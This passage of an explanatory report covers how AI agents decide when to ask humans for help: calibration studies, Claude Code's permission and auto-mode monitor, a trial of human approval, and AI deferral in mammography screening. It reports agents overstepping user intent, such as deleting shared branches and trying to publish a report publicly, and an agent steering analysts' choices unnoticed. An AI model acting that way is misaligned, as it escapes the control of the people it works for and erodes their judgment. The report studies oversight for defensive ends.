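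As in the earlier example of a ten-point bias, an agent that overstates its chance of being right acts alone too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias, whether the agent overstates or understates its chance of being right. To see how fast it rises, suppose that the loss from a wrong action is four times the loss from asking, and that the agent's true chance of being right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

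| Agent overstates its chance by | Acts alone when its true chance is above | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75% | 0.75c |
| 10 points | 65% | 0.79c |
| 20 points | 55% | 0.91c |
| 25 points | 50% (always) | 1.00c |

A small bias does little harm because it changes only decisions where acting and asking were almost equally good. The extra loss grows with the square of the bias. At 25 percentage points, the agent never asks for help and does no better than one that always asks. An agent that understated its chances by the same amounts would lose just as much.

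### Telling the model the costs

In the next experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when the probability of a correct answer was below 75%. They counted how often each model followed this rule, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
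| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and cost information to judge well when to escalate. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but made it escalate less, and cost information made almost no difference without reasoning. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain.

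Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that calculate the error rate from the accuracy given in the hint, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At 90% accuracy and a ratio of 4, for example, the result is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the model should act. The training examples covered bookings, loans and comments, with ratios from 2 to 50. The fine-tuned model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on each of these tasks, and every time on the films, which were not in the training data.

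But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the trained model made the right choice only about 84% of the time on bookings and loans. It had learned to use an accuracy figure but had no reliable way to produce one, so it invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The 84% overstates its ability, because a rough guess is good enough at most cost ratios. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so any guess in that range leads to escalation, and at a ratio of 2 the threshold is 50%, so any guess in that range leads to action. The guess matters at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time at that ratio.

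### Agents' confidence in their own work

A coding agent rarely gets such a hint, because nobody can look up its chance of fixing a new bug. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models decide without one. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

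Every model overestimated its chances of success, even when it had information about its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were broadly sensible given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

Newer agents on harder work have the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 software repairs. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

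| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before starting tasks that they carry out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

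A steady overestimate is easy to correct, as the alarmist's flood forecasts were. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction cut the average gap between GPT's estimates and its actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. The bigger problem was that the models could barely distinguish successes from failures. Given one repair that worked and one that failed, GPT rated the working one higher only 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, when guessing would give 50%. Even after correction, estimates like these are not much more useful than the base-rate forecaster's constant 8%. An agent can learn from them that it fails often, but they hardly help it choose which repairs to send to a person.

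Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT, the new prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones, which would make the two easier to tell apart, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The new prompt also cost more than twice as much per repair.

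One reason for the weak discrimination may be that stated confidence partly measures how likely a model is to stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models give an answer and a confidence level, and can later either stand by the answer or withdraw it. Their stated confidence predicts that choice better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

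The timing of the estimate matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, the models gave a successful run higher confidence than a failed one 85% of the time. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal tested ranked the successful run higher more than 60% of the time. The agents often switched lines of search, 8.5 times per run on one set of questions, so an early estimate often applied to a search the agent later abandoned. Li and colleagues recommend using the final estimate to decide whether to start again.

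That advice suits an agent that can repeat a search with little effort. It is less useful for deciding when to ask a person what the task is, because confidence is a poor guide in the first tenth of the work, which is when an answer about the goal helped most in the experiments with missing instructions.

Training may improve early estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model that carries out household chores in a text-based simulation. At each step the model estimated its chance of eventually finishing the chore, and training rewarded it according to the Brier score of that forecast against the final result. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 42 points to under 12. From the first step, the trained model could recognise which chores it was likely to fail, but it still had difficulty telling good attempts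 from bad ones at the same chore. Recognising the hard chores is more useful for deferring, because the agent can hand them over before wasting any effort.

### When the helper knows no more

As the example of the failing robot showed, a less reliable helper lowers the confidence threshold. To find by how much, write a for the chance that the helper is right. If the agent asks and follows the answer, it pays c and still has a 1 − a chance of acting wrongly. It should act alone when (1 − q)L is less than c + (1 − a)L, which rearranges to

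q > a − c/L.

With a perfect helper, a is 1 and this becomes the confidence threshold from the warehouse example.

Suppose an agent at a hotel predicts which guests will cancel, and can ask the front-desk manager for help. A wrong prediction costs 20 times as much as a question. The manager knows the regular guests and often hears about their plans, but for new guests can see only the booking record that the agent has already read.

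| | New guest | Regular guest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent is right | 55% | 90% |
| Chance the manager is right | 55% | 98% |
| Value of asking | 0 | 0.08 × 20c = 1.6c |
| Cost of asking | c | c |
| Better choice | Act alone | Ask |

The agent is only 55% confident about the new guest but should not ask the manager, who would also be guessing. It is 90% confident about the regular guest and should ask. With the ordinary confidence threshold of 95%, it would ask about both. Lowering the threshold enough to let it act alone on the new guest would also let it act alone on the regular guest.

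Language models are bad at taking a helper's accuracy into account when deciding whether to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or from an expert, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking. The models asked more often when they were less confident. But when asking was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, and the actual change was between −4 and +6.

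In the most extreme condition, models lost at least 1.5 points each time they asked the expert. Asking therefore scored −0.5 or less even when the expert was right, while answering wrongly without help scored zero. The seven models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions. In a wider test of 46 models, including some recent closed ones, 16 asked more than half the time in a similar condition.

The seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when they had to combine accuracies and costs, they found the better option on only 59% to 69% of problems. They ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the second result, given how much reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini use cost information.

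Fine-tuning cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, though the models became less consistent across situations in which asking was worth the same. You et al. also tested a few lines of ordinary code that chose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. The code did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so a developer who has measured how often a model is right can get most of the benefit without asking the model to assess itself.

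### The chance that help would improve the result

Kiyani and colleagues write v for the value of support, the chance that help would materially improve the agent's output, given the task and the agent's own attempt. A person, a database or a stronger model can all be the helper. They then choose the tasks to ask about by solving this problem:

minimise P(the agent asks), subject to P(the agent does not ask | help would have improved the output) ≤ ε.

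The agent should ask for help as rarely as possible while missing at most a share ε of the cases in which help would have made a difference. Using this limit in place of the cost-loss ratio is convenient for someone who cannot put a value on the helper's time but can say what share of those cases it is acceptable to miss.

The best policy is provably to ask whenever v, the probability that help would improve the result, is above some threshold. Suppose an agent has four tasks, with v of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. On average, help would improve one of the four. If the agent may miss 10% of such cases, it should ask about the first two tasks, which account for 90% of the expected improvements. Replacing either with a lower-value task would catch fewer cases with the same number of requests. If the agent may miss 20%, it should always ask about the first task and ask about the second two-thirds of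 the time. The agent's confidence matters only if it helps to predict v.

In practice, nobody knows v in advance, and the agent learns whether help would have improved its work only by asking. If it wrongly decides that help is useless for some kind of task and stops asking, it will never discover the mistake. The algorithm therefore occasionally asks for help at random on tasks below the threshold. If it asks for help on one in ten of these tasks, it counts each useful answer ten times to represent the similar cases it did not check. It lowers the threshold when it misses too many cases where help would have been useful, and raises it when it misses few. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of these cases it misses stays below the chosen limit plus a margin that shrinks as such cases accumulate, whatever order the tasks come in.

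The researchers tested three models on four applications, and first let each model decide when to ask for help. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column shows the share that the model would have missed if it had asked equally often but at random.

| Task and source of help | Help would improve the output | Model asked | Useful help missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
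| Diagnosis; further history and test results | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Questions about tables; database queries | 19% | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| Household robot plans; details from the resident | 51% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| Competition mathematics; hints from a stronger model | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |

In diagnosis, Gemini chose when to ask for help no better than chance. It chose better in mathematics, but it asked for help on about 65% of problems when help would have improved its answers on only 4%. Two of Qwen-2.5-7B's four results were also no better than asking at random.

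A high rate of asking is weak evidence of good judgment about when to ask. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. This suggests the agent is willing to ask, but doesn't show whether it asks about the right things.

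Kiyani and colleagues then set ε for each task to the share that the model had missed on its own and ran their algorithm. The version that learned to predict v from the task's text asked less often than the model had in all 12 combinations of model and task. A version that relied only on the model's own estimate of whether help would change its answer was erratic and sometimes asked more often than the model had.

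In three of the four applications, Kiyani and colleagues' v counts the wrong answers that help corrects but ignores the correct answers that help makes wrong. An agent that maximised corrections could therefore ask for help often without becoming more accurate. Qwen diagnosed 37.4% of patients correctly by itself and 36.9% after receiving the extra history and test results. The help corrected 10.6% of its diagnoses, so it must also have made about 11.1% wrong that had been correct. The same kind of information raised Gemini's accuracy from 49.8% to 76.5%. The hotel calculation avoids the problem by using the difference between accuracy with help and accuracy without it. Kiyani and colleagues suggest, as a future extension, measuring how much value the help adds, and such a measure could count newly wrong answers as losses.

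### Noticing that a cost is missing

All of these methods need someone to supply a loss, a cost or a limit, which a user may forget to do. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained small models to notice this omission. Eric Horvitz, who designed LookOut, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers first built 200 complete problems from 20 sets of public data, varying the costs and the wording. In one, a student has failed every course so far, and a college must decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

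Before training, when the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also moved when the prompt mentioned costs, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the expense of dropping out, for example, does not make a student more likely to do it. These models are much smaller than most of those in the contract experiment, which may explain why their choices fit their estimates much less well. Training reduced both faults, but the models still made many errors when the costs were presented in a form they had not seen, such as a bet or an insurance policy.

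The researchers then replaced one or both costs in half of the problems with an irrelevant sentence. In the student's case, the prompt might give the length of the intervention, about 45 minutes, instead of the cost of unnecessary support. The right response is to state the probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. Models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of problems before training and in 85% to 99.7% after.

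Training models to spot gaps in a problem made them worse at deciding, so Yamin and colleagues used a separate model for each task. One model is trained to check whether the problem is complete, and it passes complete problems to a second model trained only to decide. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six base models, with 88% to 99% of problems handled correctly from start to finish.

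The training targets used each model's own earlier probability, whether or not it was accurate, so a trained model can apply the costs perfectly to a bad forecast. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one, and the rule's guarantee on losses is likewise only as good as the weaker model's calibration. The system built by Yamin and colleagues names the missing cost but does not yet ask the college what unnecessary support would cost, though the college could probably answer quickly.

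## Whether human approval catches a coding agent's dangerous actions

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and some of those commands can delete data or publish something private. Many agents therefore defer to the developer by asking permission, which prevents harm only if the developer refuses the dangerous requests. Anthropic's Claude Code asked for permission by default until August 2026. It now relies on an automated check, partly because Anthropic found that people approve nearly every request, including obviously dangerous ones.

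### How Claude Code asks for permission

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode can read files in the project folder without asking. It waits for the developer to approve or refuse most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives the job of approving a coding agent's actions to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing code inside the project go ahead unchecked, because they do little harm or the developer can review them later. The second model checks almost everything else, based on what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision.

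The check starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, this first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons step by step about each flagged action, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4%. The complete check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples of this, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the local ones.

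When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the developer.

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October, it extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, though developers can still switch to manual. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

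### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5%. The check did equally well throughout. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. Part of the decline could therefore come from differences between testers, since those who approve without reading reach 50 requests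 sooner.

The check let through only six of the commands that testers refused, which makes it possible to work out how well the testers and the check would have done together.

| Who can stop the command | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 |
| Check alone | 937 |
| Either one | 943 |
| Check flags it, tester has the final say | 137 |

Adding a tester's review to the check would have stopped only six more commands. If testers could have overruled the check, they would have approved most of the commands it blocked. The last row assumes that testers would treat a flagged command like any other request, but they would probably look more closely at a rare request that came with a warning.

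In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%. The trial is better evidence because the right answer there was to refuse. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also reduced the requests they see by writing a standing rule to allow some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

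### When a request is worth making

Write p for the chance that an action is dangerous, L for the loss if it goes ahead, r for the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and c for the cost of interrupting the reviewer. Without a request, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is c + p(1 − r)L, because the reviewer still lets some dangerous actions through. The request is worth making when

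p × r × L > c.

For a perfect reviewer, r is 1 and this becomes the earlier rule for sending work to review, p > c/L. Asking for approval is worth only a seventh as much when the reviewer catches one dangerous action in seven.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause a $5,000 loss, and each interruption costs $0.10, or about five seconds of a developer's time at $72 an hour. These three figures are illustrative, but the shares of dangerous actions caught come from Anthropic's trial.

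| Reviewer | Share caught | Average loss prevented per request | Chance of danger at which $0.10 is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | $0.085 | 1 in 8,500 |
| Tester, overall | 13.6% | $0.068 | 1 in 6,800 |
| Tester, after 50 requests | 5% | $0.025 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Automated check | 89% | $0.445 | 1 in 44,500 |

At these figures, a reviewer must catch at least 20% of dangerous actions to justify the interruption, and the testers caught less than that even at the start. The automated check is worth having even if it costs as much as an interruption, and it should cost less because nobody has to stop work. It sometimes blocks harmless actions, but if it does so 0.4% of the time and each wrong block wastes $1, that reduces its value by only $0.004 per action.

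The $0.10 also leaves out the effect of each request on later ones. Coffee growers answered fewer calls after a false alarm, and the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, or about 0.24 percentage points per request. If an extra request lowers that share by 0.24 points for each of the next 50 requests, and the expected loss from an unchecked action is $0.50, the extra request adds an expected loss of 50 × 0.0024 × $0.50 = $0.06. This is nearly as much as the $0.068 that an average request to a tester saves.

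A larger loss can reverse the answer. If the action could destroy a live database worth $1 million, asking even an inattentive tester saves $13.60 on average. Asking the tester about actions the check has already allowed saves about $0.57 for each action checked, because six of the 1,053 commands got past the check but not the tester. That is still well above $0.10, and a developer who knows the database should catch more than the testers did.

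Anthropic similarly still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such work and checks each action himself. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, roughly the same trade-off as in the formula.

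### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The gap in the trial is too large to be chance, but the paid testers were working on code they did not own, with no database of their own at risk. Developers working on their own systems would probably read more carefully. In the March post, Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

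The dangerous commands in the trial were also meant to be obvious. Some of the hardest real cases, like the request to clean up old branches, depend on what the user intended, and a developer has an advantage in judging that. The check caught 83% of the 52 real cases, but with so few cases, its true rate could be several points higher or lower. Anthropic drew these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so a person had caught some of them.

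Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the trial because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each do serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode. If other developers switch to manual review for production work, as Kunsman does,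 manual sessions will include more of the tasks in which a mistake is serious.

Independent studies support the broader finding that developers approve many requests without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because they use agents more, but the result gives little reason to think that knowing the risks is enough to make people check.

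*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even a developer who read such a request carefully might not have known to refuse it. These reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people seldom report the dangerous actions they stopped.

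Approvals given out of fatigue can also mislead a system that learns from them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A developer who has approved 50 file deletions may be happy with all of them, or may have stopped reading the requests. An agent that stops asking about deletions because of those approvals could be relying on the developer's least careful decisions.

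### Asking less often, and about plans

The low figures in the trial come from people answering a long series of mostly harmless requests, so they may not apply to every kind of review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes oversight harder, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight requires. They want developers to give the supervisor's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. On this view, a 13.6% catch rate is a reason to redesign the requests before giving up on human review.

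An agent can ask for approval less often if it is allowed to run commands freely in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can't reach anything important. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cuts Claude Code's requests by 84%. If the remaining requests include all the dangerous ones, the chance that each is dangerous rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,600. If developers also stay as alert as the testers were early in a session, each request prevents an average loss of $0.53 instead of $0.068, which justifies an interruption that costs $0.10. The benefit depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic says that a sandbox takes a lot of upkeep.

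Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Developers review plans less often than commands, and they can usually judge better than the agent whether a plan describes the work they want done. Rejecting a plan can also prevent a lot of wasted work. If reading a plan takes two minutes, which costs $2.40 at the same wage, and each rejection avoids $20 of useless work, reviewing a plan saves 0.39 × $20 − $2.40 = $5.40 on average.

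The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they notice danger in them. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. The trial put its dangerous commands in requests for single actions, so it did not test whether testers would have spotted the same commands in a plan.

A good plan can still lead to a dangerous action when something unexpected happens. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked the attempt. Human approval of a plan to upload the report internally would not have prevented this, because the public site was not part of the plan. Reviewing plans helps settle what the agent should do, but something still has to check the individual actions.

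Rules written in advance have a similar weakness. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated model, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked fewer of the actions that overstepped the agent's task than the other two methods did. Yan also found that people explicitly approved most of the overstepping actions as they came up, so neither written rules nor case-by-case approval was reliable.

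### When the agent recommends an option

People who read a plan closely may still accept the agent's view of it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end it. They made four choices, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

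*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which a coin flip decided which option an agent would favor for each choice. The agent then made the best honest case for that option to analysts who did not know about the coin flips. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean that its preference had no effect. When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

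The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation. This shifted the analysts' recommendations by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But knowing the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. So an analyst could judge independently at the end and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the agent's earlier preferences. Asking for approval only of the finished work would come too late to prevent this.

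Following the agent was harmful because the choice no longer reflected the analyst's own judgment, which was the reason for leaving it to a person. Unlike approving a dangerous command, it was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. The study was small and the cooperative was fictional. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect of 72 percentage points on the four choices is hard to explain by flexible analysis alone.

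An agent could ask for a decision without recommending one, or present the case for each option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing agents to state such choices openly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test this, and it would take more of the analyst's time than a single recommendation, so it makes most sense for the few choices that could change the result. In the farming study, an agent could first run the analysis with both measures of crop yield, and ask the analyst to choose only if the two led to different recommendations.

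## How breast screening and prescribing divide decisions between AI and clinicians

A radiologist and an AI system reading the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can each miss a cancer. Under the rule for the hotel agent, which allows for helpers who make mistakes, an AI should act alone when its chance of being right is above the helper's chance minus c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from a mistake. If a clinician is right 93% of the time and asking costs 5% of the loss from a mistake, the threshold is 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88. An AI with a 90% chance of being right should then decide by itself, although the clinician is more accurate, because three extra percentage points of accuracy are worth less than the clinician's time.

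The 93% is an average, but as with the hotel manager, the choice of who decides should depend on the chance of being right on the case at hand. A clinician might be very good at routine cases and much weaker at hard ones, while the AI is equally good at both.

| | Routine (75% of cases) | Hard (25% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right | 98% | 78% | 93% |
| AI is right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
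| Threshold for acting alone | 93% | 73% | 88% |
| Average loss if the AI acts alone | 0.10L | 0.10L | 0.10L |
| Average loss if the AI asks | 0.07L | 0.27L | 0.12L |

With the average threshold of 88%, the AI would decide every case and lose an average of 0.10L per case. If it instead handed the routine cases to the clinician and kept the hard ones, the average loss would fall to 0.078L. An instruction to refer hard cases to the clinician would reverse this better division.

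### Learning which cases to hand over

Chow's 1970 rule sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, so whether a classifier abstains depends only on its own uncertainty. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", which trains the AI on the decisions of the person it may defer to, as well as the right answers. The AI can then learn which cases that person is good at.

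In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a system that can defer to an expert, with a guarantee that, given enough data, it learns the best rule for when to defer. To diagnose cancer, their model has three outputs, "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer". On each past case, training rewards the output that matches the true diagnosis, and rewards "defer" if the expert got that case right. The outputs end up proportional to the probability of each diagnosis and the probability that the expert is right. If the model estimates an 80% chance of cancer and a 90% chance that the expert is right, the outputs are in the ratio 80 : 20 : 90, and the model defers because the third is largest. This version includes no penalty for consulting the expert.

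The three outputs must add up to 100%, so here they are 42%, 11% and 47%. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick pointed out in 2022 that calculating the expert's accuracy from such outputs can give a figure above 100%, and they proposed a variant that avoids this. The flaw matters to a hospital that wants to subtract c/L, because it needs the probability itself, not just the ranking.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, works with an existing diagnostic AI. It learns the range of AI scores in which the clinician does better, using only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis from past cases. On past British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers.

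Dividing cases this way can help even when the AI is not the better reader overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past German scans in which the AI decided the cases it could confidently call normal and assisted a radiologist with the rest.

| | AI alone | Average radiologist | Cases divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 84.6% | 87.2% | 89.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

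All of these methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers connected Google's mammography AI to 12 British screening sites, without letting it affect care, and found that conditions had shifted enough to require a new threshold. A hospital's deferral rule, learned from last year's scores, would need the same correction.

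### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI score to decide which scans needed both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read nearly all the others. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

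*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up, which made it possible to count interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after one screening has led to no diagnosis and before the next.

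| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened while doing 44% fewer readings, and they raised only seven more false alarms. At 50 scans an hour, the fewer readings save about 970 hours. This may have only a modest effect on a clinic's staffing, since *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, notes that a reading takes under a minute and is only part of a breast radiologist's work.

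The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a plain reduction. The trial was mainly designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it did narrowly. This is still a good result for a method that removes almost half the readings.

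Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. The groups should have been equally prone to cancer, so many of the 65 extra cases are probably tumours that would otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a tumour that would never have caused trouble raises the share found at screening but doesn't help the woman. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that such tumours don't explain the increase. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group at the next screening.

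The radiologists often overrode the score. They were told to recall women whose scans were in roughly the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false positives, and they recalled only 39% of them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that 490 of the trial's first 80,000 women had scans in this group. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling the other 301 automatically would have increased recalls in the AI group by 35%. The radiologists were far more discriminating than the testers who approved dangerous software commands, perhaps because more than a quarter of the scans in this group showed cancer.

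### Scans that no radiologist reads

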